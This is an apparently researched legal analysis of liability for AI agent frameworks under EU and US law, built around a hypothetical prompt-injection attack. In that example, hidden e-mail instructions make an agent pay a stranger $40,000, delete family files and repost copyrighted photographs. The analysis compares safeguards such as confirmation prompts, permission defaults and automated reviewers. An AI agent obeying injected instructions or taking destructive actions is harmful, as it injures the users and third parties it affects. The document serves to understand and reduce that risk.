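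When a company publishes a free framework and sells hosting for it, the hosted version is a product like any other. The free download is harder to classify, because the directive also covers products that a business gives away. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app in Austria, suspects that the business context matters more than the software being free, but isn't certain. That seems right if the download exists mainly to win customers for the hosting. A company whose engineers only contribute to someone else's project has a much better claim to the exclusion.

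Developers can also lose the exclusion by taking personal data in exchange for the software. The recitals make an exception for data used only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. A framework that collects crash reports only to fix security flaws could stay outside the directive, but one that requires users to provide their conversations for advertising or model training could not. The exception also doesn't cover data used to design more attractive features, so a developer that wants to rely on the exclusion should collect very little.

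If a company sells a household assistant that includes the volunteers' free code, the company is liable for defects in that code and the volunteers are not. Under the directive, it cannot recover from them what it pays in compensation, because they were never liable. This division is sensible because the company can test the code, buy insurance and charge its customers for both.

### Unsafe by European standards

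Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, not what the particular victim expected. The claimant doesn't have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, which many American states require. The existence of a better product isn't enough on its own to prove a defect.

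The court must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The recitals give the example of a machine operator whose concentration lapses. Someone who approves a dangerous command after clicking through hundreds of harmless ones is in a very similar position, and Anthropic's test of permission prompts suggests that manufacturers should expect such lapses. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a page of documentation about prompt injection would be a weak defence.

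The court also considers how other products are likely to affect the product in question. A framework's developer should therefore expect people to connect weak models as well as strong ones. The developer cannot avoid liability by blaming the model's unpredictability, because under the recitals a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected and harmful behaviour.

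A security weakness can be a defect, but a framework is not defective merely because prompt injection sometimes works. If nobody can prevent these attacks completely, the public is not entitled to expect complete immunity. People can more reasonably expect an agent to ask for confirmation before it deletes a family's photographs, whoever wrote the instruction.

A manufacturer has a defence if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. This defence would fail for prompt injection because researchers have described it publicly since at least 2023. Finland plans to exclude the defence altogether, as it did under its old law.

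### Models and skills as components

A commercial framework usually depends on a model that runs on another company's servers. The directive treats such a model as a component because it is a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product cannot perform one of its functions. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the product's manufacturer or the component's maker. This rule applies only if the manufacturer supplied the component or agreed to its inclusion. The component's maker can avoid liability by proving that the fault was in the design of the whole product or in the manufacturer's instructions.

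A developer does not agree to a connection merely by making it possible or by recommending certain brands. The developer of a framework that lets its operator connect any of a dozen models is therefore not liable for a defect in the chosen model, though the framework's own design must still be reasonably safe with the models people are likely to choose. A developer that presents one model as part of the package is liable for defects in that model.

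The same distinction applies to skills. Under the recitals, the manufacturer of a smart television advertised as including a video app is liable for defects in the app, even though the buyer has to download it from another company's website. A developer that advertises a framework as able to manage a home's heating through an outside skill would be in much the same position, while one that only allows outside skills would not.

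A skill written in plain English might not count as a product, because the directive excludes information. The recitals give e-books and bare source code as examples. But an agent carries out the instructions in a skill, so a court could reasonably treat the skill as software rather than information.

A software firm with few staff and low turnover can agree with a larger manufacturer that the manufacturer will not seek reimbursement from the firm for a defective software component. The agreement does not affect the injured person's rights. If the developer is outside the Union, the injured person can also sue the product's importer or the developer's authorised representative, but a framework downloaded directly from an American website may have neither.

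### Evidence and presumptions

European courts have traditionally given claimants less access to an opponent's documents than American courts have. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It may also require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form. Reed Smith warns that in many member states a company's communications with its in-house lawyers are not privileged, so the company may have to disclose them as well.

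A developer whose framework runs on other people's computers may have design documents and bug reports but no record of the incident. The developer can ask the court to order the claimant to produce the agent's logs, if they still exist.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Article 10 makes this easier by requiring courts to presume some of these things, unless the defendant proves otherwise:

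- **Defect**, if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- **Defect**, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- **Defect**, if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- **Causation**, if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- **Either or both**, if proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

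The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. An agent that erases a photograph collection when its user asks for the weather is a good equivalent. The presumption of causation could matter more often, because it helps victims who cannot prove that a missing safeguard would have prevented their loss. A European user who lost photographs could argue that such a loss is typical of a missing confirmation step. The developer would then have to show that the user would have approved the deletion anyway.

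The last presumption is the most disputed. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of difficulty, and a claimant can rely on the presumption without explaining how an AI system works. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), the Swedish and Finnish drafts omit the word "excessive", which may make the presumption easier to obtain in those countries. The European Justice Forum, a business group in Brussels, wants the Commission to publish guidance on these vague terms.

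The complaint has some merit, because the directive was meant to stop countries from offering different levels of protection. But a more exact threshold would be difficult to write, since two people with identical losses can face very different problems in proving their claims if only one has a log of what the agent did.

### Updates after release

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect came from software or a related service within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, so the ability to supply them prolongs its responsibility under the directive, although it creates no liability in American copyright law.

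The directive does not require anyone to publish updates, but a developer that leaves a dangerous flaw unrepaired may have to pay for the harm. It is not liable for harm caused by the owner's failure to install an update it supplied. Claims generally expire ten years after the product reached the market.

It is less clear how a developer can end its control. Announcing that support has stopped may not be enough, because the definition depends on whether the developer can supply updates, not whether it intends to. A company that still runs the download page for an old framework would struggle to prove that it had lost that ability.

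### What the third-party rule means for prompt injection

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of an outsider who exploits a security weakness. A developer therefore cannot reduce its liability by blaming the person who wrote a hidden instruction, though it could in some American states.

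Suppose a man connects a commercial agent to the archive where his family keeps its photographs. A stranger sends him an e-mail with hidden text, and the agent erases the archive. His sister loses her only copies. If the framework was defective, she can claim her whole loss from its manufacturer. The stranger's crime doesn't reduce her claim, and neither does her brother's decision to give the agent more access than it needed, provided that she is not legally responsible for him. The manufacturer may recover part of the money from the stranger or the brother under national law.

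The brother's own claim is weaker. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault, for example by negligently failing to install an update that would have prevented the attack.

This rule applies only after the claimant has established a defect, with or without a presumption. A successful injection proves that the agent followed a third party's instructions, but the court must still decide whether the public had a right to expect better protection. Proving that it did will probably be the hardest part of the case for most victims of prompt injection.

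### Which losses count

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a company has no rights of its own. Article 6 covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself, property used exclusively for work, and data used for work, even if the owner also uses the data privately. The table applies these rules to harm from a defective commercial agent.

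| What the agent does | Can the victim recover under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Pays a forged invoice | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Orders 500 chairs instead of 50 | No, for the same reason |
| Turns off the heating, so that pipes burst in a home | Yes |
| Disables a medical device and injures a patient | Yes |
| Erases the only copy of family photographs | Yes |
| Erases photographs that the owner can restore for free | Probably not, because there is no material loss |
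| Erases a freelance designer's work for clients | No, because the data is professional |
| Ruins samples in a company's laboratory | No, because the victim is a company |
| Publishes private letters | Not for the loss of privacy alone |

Even a successful claim over lost photographs may bring in little money. The directive covers the cost of restoring lost data, but national law determines whether the owner can also recover for distress.

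The directive therefore does not cover mistaken payments, the most obvious accident with a shopping or bookkeeping agent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about companies that sell agents under their own brands, and reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses from their own AI agents. A small business whose agent sends a deposit to a thief cannot rely on the directive's presumptions or its rule about third parties.

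A claimant may have claims outside the directive, which leaves contract law and most fault-based liability in place. French law can compensate someone who lost only money through another person's fault, while German tort law generally does not. Contract claims depend on the terms. A developer cannot use its terms to exclude liability under the directive, so "as is" in a free software licence would not protect a company that sold a defective product containing the code.

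### The Cyber Resilience Act

The directive lets people claim compensation after an accident. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 is meant to prevent some of those accidents, and as a regulation it applies without national legislation. According to the Commission's summary, quoted in *Cyber Resilience Act* (Tsai, 2026), manufacturers of connected hardware and software must take account of cybersecurity in planning, design, development and maintenance, and must deal with vulnerabilities throughout a product's life. Most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027.

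Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) sets out the timetable. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product, or a severe incident affecting the product's security, must give an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a remedy becomes available for a vulnerability, and within one month for a severe incident.

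Prompt injection does not fit this timetable well. A company selling a framework would take a risk by adopting OpenClaw's policy of closing reports that show only prompt injection, because the Act's definition of a vulnerability includes a product's susceptibility to attack. If criminals were using one hidden instruction to take over its customers' agents, a regulator might well expect the company to give a warning within a day.

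The Act has lighter rules for open-source software stewards. A steward is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. OpenClaw's foundation could qualify if companies build products on its code. Stewards must have a documented cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. They must also report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they take part in development. The article imposing these duties takes effect in December 2027, and regulators cannot fine stewards for breaking them.

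A manufacturer that breaks the Act may also lose a product liability case more easily, because the court must presume a defect if the manufacturer ignored a mandatory security requirement meant to prevent the damage. This presumption does not apply to volunteer projects outside the directive.

### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission proposed a separate directive for claims that somebody's fault had led an AI system to cause harm. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume a link between the defendant's fault and what the system did. It could have helped companies and people who had lost only money, provided national law already compensated such losses.

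The proposal divided the European Parliament from the start. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports an early debate in which a Liberal member called the proposal "profoundly unnecessary" and said nobody had found a case that existing law did not cover. Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, answered that companies already faced 27 different liability laws. The Parliament's internal market committee considered the proposal premature, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

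In February 2025, the Commission decided to withdraw its proposed AI liability rules, citing a lack of agreement and calls for simpler digital rules (Sasdelli, *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*). It formally withdrew them on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026). Axel Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, wrote to the Commission asking it to revive an updated version (Agence Europe, *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*).

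Break-ins by AI agents reopened the dispute in 2026. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin in October that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir that several members of the European Parliament saw gaps in the law, because neither the public nor European businesses were fully protected when large companies ran harmful experiments.

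On 22 October the Parliament debated the question. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Maltese Social Democrat Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that its manufacturer has to pay. She wants a liability act that also covers AI testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the Greens and Socialists were living on "a completely different planet" and that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook, parts of which were not yet in force.

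The new product rules already provide much of what van Sparrentak calls for with her comparison. From 9 December, a commercial AI system that burns down a house falls under the same directive as the charger. Her argument is stronger for harm caused during testing, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The developer of an agent that breaks into a European computer during a test in California may be able to prove both. A victim such as Hugging Face could not claim under the directive in any case, because it is a company.

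Kokalari's answer does not fill that gap, because the AI Act lets regulators demand information and impose fines but gives injured people no claim for damages. She has a better argument against reviving the old proposal unchanged. The proposal would have made fault easier to prove without deciding who owes a duty to whom, so a German business whose agent paid a thief would still have had to find a national rule that compensated purely financial losses.

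## Design choices that shift responsibility

Imagine two companies that each sell an agent framework to households for $20 a month. Both frameworks use the same model.

Version A runs on the customer's own machine. It starts with few permissions, requires approval for payments and deletions, and marks outside text as untrusted. Its developer publishes updates but receives no record of what the agent does. Version B sends every action through its developer's servers. It starts with full access to the customer's accounts and files, requires no approval for any action, and does not mark outside text. It comes with ready-made templates and a skill registry, and its developer advertises it as an assistant that never interrupts.

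A woman who sells pottery from home asks her agent to handle the morning's e-mail. One e-mail contains hidden instructions from a stranger. The agent pays $40,000 of her savings into an account she has never dealt with, deletes family files that cost $2,500 to restore, and reposts on her website 30 photographs by a professional photographer. The photographer had published and registered each picture separately.

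With Version B, she discovers all this in the evening. With Version A, she had already given the agent access to her bank, files and website, and she approved the payment and the deletion after barely glancing at the requests. Version A does not ask for approval before posting, so with both versions the agent reposted the photographs without asking her.

### What the losses are worth in court

The photographer can claim statutory damages. According to the Congressional Research Service, these run from $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 30 photographs, the amounts are:

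- Minimum: 30 × $750 = $22,500
- Ordinary maximum: 30 × $30,000 = $900,000
- Maximum if wilful: 30 × $150,000 = $4,500,000

The stranger plainly owes this money, and is the only person here who clearly acted wilfully. The customer might owe it too, because direct infringement requires no intent, but she can argue that she never chose to copy anything. If she is liable but had no reason to know of the copying, the court may reduce the award to $200 a work, or $6,000 in total, though a copyright notice on the published photographs could prevent that reduction. Version B's developer is a possible defendant because its servers made the copies. Infringers who are jointly liable share one award for each work, so the photographer cannot collect the full sum from each of them.

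Most of the other money falls outside product liability. The $40,000 is pure economic loss, which neither product law in most US states nor the EU's Directive 2024/2853 covers. The directive covers the $2,500 if the framework was defective, but American courts disagree about whether lost data is property damage. If the customer has to pay the photographer and then sues the developer to recover the money, that is also pure economic loss. Even if the photographer receives only $22,500, product liability covers at most $2,500 of the $65,000 total, or about 4 per cent.

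A negligence claim for the $40,000 faces a similar obstacle. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), California's Supreme Court refused to let a borrower sue his bank in negligence for financial losses that arose from their mortgage contract. Both developers have a contract with the customer, so her best claim for the savings may depend on the contract's terms or the developer's advertising promises.

### Defaults in current frameworks

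Several real frameworks treat commands much as one version or the other does. The table lists their usual defaults, based on documentation from June 2026 for Codex and November 2026 for the others.

| Framework | Default for commands | Who reviews a risky command |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Runs them on the host computer without asking | Nobody, unless the operator changes the setting |
| Claude Code, interactive sessions | Runs what an automated reviewer allows | A second model |
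| Codex | Works freely in the project folder, without network access | The user, if the agent needs to go further |
| Hermes Agent | Runs those that match no pattern on a danger list | A second model, then the user in unclear cases |

OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* also offers a "cautious" preset, which an operator can switch on with one command. The agent must then ask before running any program that isn't already approved. In the documentation for a May release, OpenClaw's maintainers called the default "YOLO" ("you only live once").

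The maintainers have questioned that default. In OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, they call running without prompts "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use". They added an optional mode in which a model reviews commands not on the approved list, but did not change the default. By July, OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommended the reviewed mode for coding agents. According to OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*, new sessions in a managed worktree (a separate working copy of a code project) now start with automated review.

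A claimant could use these documents to show that Version B's lack of any check is unusual, and that OpenClaw's maintainers saw reasons for a safer setting. But the comparison is imperfect because Claude Code and Codex are mainly programming tools, and an assistant that pays household bills has different needs.

### Where actions run

If the bank sued under the hacking statute, Version A's developer could rely on *Amazon v. Perplexity*, because the customer's own machine made the connection. Version B's developer is probably more exposed because Version B connects to the bank from the developer's servers, but the Ninth Circuit has not decided whether hosting an AI agent in this way counts as "accessing" a site. A hacking claim over this incident would probably fail against both developers, since neither intended the access.

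Where the software runs matters more for the photographs, because Version B's servers uploaded them. The photographer can therefore try to sue Version B's developer for direct infringement without proving intent. The developer would cite *Cablevision*, but the customers in that case chose the programmes themselves, whereas only the stranger chose these photographs. The better view is probably that the stranger made the copies using Version B's machines, though that too is an inference.

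### Starting permissions

Giving an agent broad permissions mainly strengthens claims for negligence and defective design. Courts have long weighed a design's risks against its benefits, but applying that test to an agent's permissions is an inference from cases about physical machines.

By default, Codex can change files only in the current workspace, and its commands have no network access until the user allows it, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI also requires its own staff to keep Codex in a sandbox, according to *Running Codex safely*. If Version B had confined its agent to one folder by default, any family files outside that folder would have survived even if nobody had noticed the attack.

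The same default would have done less to protect the savings. The customer wanted help with her bills and would probably have opened the bank connection herself, as she did with Version A. A limit on the size of payments would have been more useful. The permissions argument is stronger for the $2,500 than for the $40,000.

OpenClaw's maintainers advise operators to start with the smallest access that works. They also publish a short configuration that blocks commands and confines file tools to the agent's workspace. A claimant suing over a permissive default would ask why those settings were not already on. The maintainers say they designed OpenClaw as a personal assistant for one trusted operator. That explains why it treats its owner's instructions as trusted, but an agent that only its owner uses can still receive a hostile e-mail.

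Version A's developer can also argue that the customer chose to grant the access. In many states a jury would reduce her damages for her own carelessness, though probably not by much if the framework included no explanation of what each permission allowed.

### Confirmation

The customer may struggle to prove that the missing confirmation step in Version B caused her loss, even though it looks like that version's worst feature. With Version A, she approved the payment. If she would have done the same with Version B, a confirmation request would not have prevented the loss.

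A jury in the case against Version B would not know what she would have done, but it could reasonably infer that she would have refused to send $40,000 to a stranger. The developer would answer with evidence that people approve requests out of habit. In Anthropic's test, paid testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

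Those figures do not show how people respond to a rare question about a large sum. Anthropic also found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. This suggests that people consider a question when they understand what it is about, though they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

A framework can skip most questions and keep the few that matter, as Hermes Agent shows. When a user turns off its approval prompts, it still asks before giving a payment card to a web page, according to its maker, Nous Research. It also refuses certain catastrophic commands, such as wiping the whole disk, whatever the settings. Version B's developer might also argue that asking about payments would spoil a product meant to work without interruption, but Hermes Agent is good evidence against that.

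The wording of Version A's confirmation requests could decide the claim against its developer. If the screen showed an unfamiliar recipient and the amount, $40,000, the customer bears most of the responsibility for the payment. If it showed only a tool's name and a line of code, she could argue that the confirmation step was badly designed. This analysis again applies settled principles to new facts.

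Version A also has a gap, because it does not ask before publishing. IMDA recommends human approval for messages sent on an organisation's behalf, so asking first would have been feasible. But the omission creates little legal risk for the developer, because it is most likely to harm the photographer, and product law does not cover the photographer's loss.

### Outside text

Marking outside text takes little work, so a developer's failure to do it helps a claimant who alleges negligence or a design defect. Version A's developer did mark outside text, but this helps its defense only a little, because tests of similar markers have given mixed results and the attack succeeded anyway. No court has ruled on the point.

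OpenClaw labels external content and removes character sequences that some models could mistake for the start of a new speaker's turn, so that they do not treat text from a web page as coming from the framework. An operator can turn the labels off for certain sources, but the setting's name includes the words "allow unsafe external content", so an operator who switches it on will find it hard to claim ignorance of the risk.

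OpenClaw's maintainers describe system prompt instructions as soft guidance and say hard enforcement comes from tool restrictions, approvals, sandboxes and control over who can send messages. A claimant could quote this against any developer who relied on markers alone. The best argument against Version B's developer is probably that they combined several omissions, letting unmarked text direct an agent that had full access and never asked for approval. Each omission might be defensible if one of the other safeguards had been in place.

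### Bundled templates

Suppose the agent reposted the photographs using one of Version B's templates, which collects pictures from addresses the customer supplies and puts them on a website. In Version A, the customer would have had to write those instructions herself. By supplying the template, the developer has written some of the instructions the agent follows.

That does not make the developer a contributory infringer. People can use the template for their own pictures or licensed ones, so it has substantial lawful uses under the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox*. The legal authority for this is as strong as any in the comparison. A law firm writing in the National Law Review advises AI companies that the lawful-use defence is strongest when the lawful use is real and central to the product.

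The result could be different if the developer had filled the template with the addresses of photographers who had not agreed to reposting. A court might then judge the template separately from the framework, as the judge in *Nazemian v. NVIDIA* did with a set of scripts. *Nazemian* is one trial judge's ruling on allegations, so it is much weaker support for the claim than *Cox* is for the defence.

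### The skill registry

Version A has no registry, so its developer answers only for its own code. Its customers may still install skills from elsewhere that nobody has checked. Version B's developer hosts skills written by strangers. Section 230 would probably protect it from most claims that it should have removed a malicious skill. The Ninth Circuit's decision about Apple's App Store supports this, although applying it to skills that an agent runs automatically would be new.

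According to The Hacker News (2026), for example, ClawHub reviews skills using the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. It automatically approves skills with a benign result, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans every active skill daily. ClawHub began scanning after a wave of attacks. Unit 42, a security research team, found that one publisher had put identical malicious code into most of its skills.

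Skills written without malicious intent can be dangerous too. The security firm Snyk examined 3,984 skills and found that 283 (about 7 per cent) had critical flaws that exposed credentials, according to TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills*.

A developer that reviews skills for its registry should be no more liable for the harmful ones it misses than a developer that reviews none, because Congress passed section 230 in 1996 partly to stop penalizing online services for screening. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court had treated an online service as the publisher of its users' messages partly because it screened them. Four years earlier, a service that screened nothing had escaped liability.

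The developer can still face liability for overstating what its review achieves, for instance by labelling a scanned skill "safe". OpenClaw's maintainers warn users that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe, and ask people who find a flaw in a third-party skill to report it to the skill's publisher.

### Updates and logs

Both developers can correct a flaw, but Version B's can do so for every customer at once. Under the American Law Institute's product liability Restatement, a seller may have to warn customers about a danger it discovers after the sale. The duty depends partly on whether the seller can identify and reach those at risk. Version B's developer can easily do both, while Version A's can at least put a notice in its next update. State courts differ on how far they accept the duty, and applying it to frameworks is an inference.

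Neither developer should delay a repair for fear that it will look like an admission. In federal court, a claimant generally cannot use a change made after an accident to prove that the earlier design was defective, though the court may admit it to show that the change was feasible if the developer denies that. California is less protective, because its Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). The federal rule would not exclude doubts the developer published before the accident, such as the OpenClaw maintainers' statement that their default was too blunt.

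Logs can help either side, since they might show that the customer approved a payment or that the agent made it without asking. Li describes how OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and says it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why.

OpenClaw keeps session transcripts on the user's disk, where an agent with full disk access could delete them along with the family files. Codex exports logs to a monitoring system only if the user turns this on. Version A could keep a protected record on the customer's machine, which would preserve the evidence without sending her private messages to the developer.

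Version B's central logs are harder for an intruder to erase, but they also show what its developer knew. If they recorded the same hidden instruction being used to rob other customers the week before, the developer would struggle to defend its failure to respond. American courts punish parties who destroy evidence once they expect a lawsuit, but generally do not require a private developer to have recorded it.

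### Advertising

The promise never to interrupt mainly affects the question of blame, because a developer who sells freedom from supervision can hardly argue that the customer should have been supervising. The promise may also persuade a jury that ordinary customers expected the agent to be safe when left alone, although the developer would reply that nobody who read it could have expected a confirmation request. It is poor evidence of inducement under *Grokster* because it does not encourage anyone to copy photographs, and it is not false, since Version B does not interrupt.

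A specific promise of safety would carry more legal risk. Under the commercial code, a seller's factual statement about goods can become an express warranty, and a buyer can recover purely financial losses if the statement is untrue. Courts often apply the code to software, though less readily to hosted services. If Version B's advertisement had said that the agent never pays an unfamiliar recipient, the customer would have had a much better claim to her $40,000 than product liability gives her. An "as is" clause would not easily cancel such a specific promise.

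Nous Research's *Secure Hermes on a Work Machine* calls the Hermes framework "secure-by-default" and lists the protections in a fresh installation. A court might treat the general phrase as sales talk but the listed protections as factual claims. OpenClaw's maintainers, by contrast, tell users that no setup is perfectly secure and call OpenClaw both a product and an experiment. These disclosures make a claim of deception harder to support, but they do not excuse a bad default.

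### More control, more exposure

Version B's developer could have stopped the payment, the deletion and the uploads, because all three went through its servers. A simple rule about new recipients would have held back the $40,000. A developer that used this power well would have a strong defence to a claim of careless design. But the same power helps the photographer prove that the developer could have stopped the infringement, which is one of the two elements of a vicarious liability claim.

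A company that cared only about copyright might therefore choose to see and control as little as possible. In this incident, ordinary copyright damages could reach $900,000, while the customer's own losses are $42,500. Comparing these figures overstates the incentive, because the photographer must also prove that the company profited directly from the infringement, which is difficult when customers pay a flat fee, as they do for Version B.

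Running the safeguard on the customer's machine avoids much of the conflict. Version A's confirmation step, for example, stops an action without giving the developer any control over it. A local safeguard therefore gives the developer most of the benefit in a design case while adding almost no risk in a copyright case. This is an inference from separate lines of cases, but nothing in them suggests that writing a local safeguard amounts to supervising its users.

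Automated review can also work without the developer's servers. OpenClaw's optional reviewer uses a model that the operator chooses. According to Anthropic, Claude Code increasingly relies on the company's servers to review actions. It blocks an action if the server's check returns no verdict. This arrangement protects users and adds little to Anthropic's control, because Anthropic usually supplies the model too. If a framework developer that supplies no model moved review to its own servers, it would gain a new power to stop its users' actions.

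Local safeguards have limits, though. Version A's developer cannot see that the same e-mail is attacking a thousand customers, whereas Version B's could notice the first theft and block the rest. It would be unfortunate if copyright law discouraged such monitoring. Congress has already dealt with a similar problem for websites. The copyright safe harbour does not require a service to monitor its users, and courts have held that a service does not lose the protection merely because it can remove material. A rule that safety monitoring does not count as control over infringement would extend the same idea to agents.

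### The value of not knowing

Ignorance gives a developer some protection when a claim requires knowledge. Version B's developer would be safer from a claim of aiding the theft if nobody at the company had heard of this attack. But a developer cannot protect itself by refusing to look. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated wilful blindness as knowledge. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company that routed complaints about stolen money to an unread mailbox might meet that test, but one that never built a monitoring system probably would not.

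After *Cox*, a provider gains little protection from copyright liability by not knowing about infringement, because knowledge alone no longer makes it a contributory infringer, and vicarious liability never depended on knowledge.

Not knowing about a risk is a poor defence to negligence and product claims. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a worker developed asbestosis and cancer after years of handling insulation. A federal appeals court held the manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert, which meant they had to keep up with scientific discoveries and test their products. A court that followed *Borel* would hold a framework developer to the same standard, even one who had never read about prompt injection.

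A lack of records may still help a developer in practice, because the customer has to prove what happened and may be unable to without a log. But missing data could hurt the developer in California, where it may have to justify the design. A developer that sells a framework therefore has good reason to test it thoroughly before release, even if it chooses not to monitor its customers afterwards.

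### Both versions under every test

The last column shows how firm the authority is. "Inference" means that the legal rule exists but its application to an agent framework is largely untested.

| Test | Version A | Version B | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking statute | Did not enter the bank's computers | May have entered them, but without intent | One appeals ruling for A, inference for B |
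| Direct copyright infringement | Very unlikely | Possible, because its servers made the copies | Inference |
| Tool tailored to infringement | Protected | Protected, unless a template serves only infringement | Supreme Court, with one trial ruling on judging parts |
| Inducement | No evidence | Advertisement does not promote copying | Supreme Court |
| Vicarious copyright liability | No control | Control likely, direct profit doubtful | Appeals courts, inference for agents |
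| Aiding the theft | Not liable | Not liable unless it knew of this attack | Supreme Court on federal statutes, but state law varies |
| Unfair practice (FTC) | Unlikely | Possible if many customers lose money | One appeals ruling on cheques, inference for agents |
| Section 230 | Not relevant | Protects hosted skills, but not its own code or promises | Appeals courts, inference for skills |
| Whether it is a product | Probably | Probably, though it can argue that it is a service | Trial rulings, with disagreement |
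| Design: risks against benefits | Good defence | Weak defence | Settled test, inference |
| Design: consumer expectations | Weak claim | Stronger claim, but uncertain | Settled test, inference |
| Failure to warn | Good defence if its requests were clear | Weak defence if it did not explain the danger | Settled test, inference |
| Negligence | Good defence | Weak defence on carelessness | Settled test, inference |
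| Economic loss rule | Probably bars the $40,000 | Probably bars the $40,000 | Most states, with exceptions |
| Express warranty | No promise in the example | A false promise of safety could make it liable for the $40,000 | Settled for goods, less clear for hosted software |
| EU product directive, for sales from 9 December 2026 | Up to the $2,500, but a defect is hard to prove | Up to the $2,500, and a defect is easier to prove | Text of the directive, no rulings yet |
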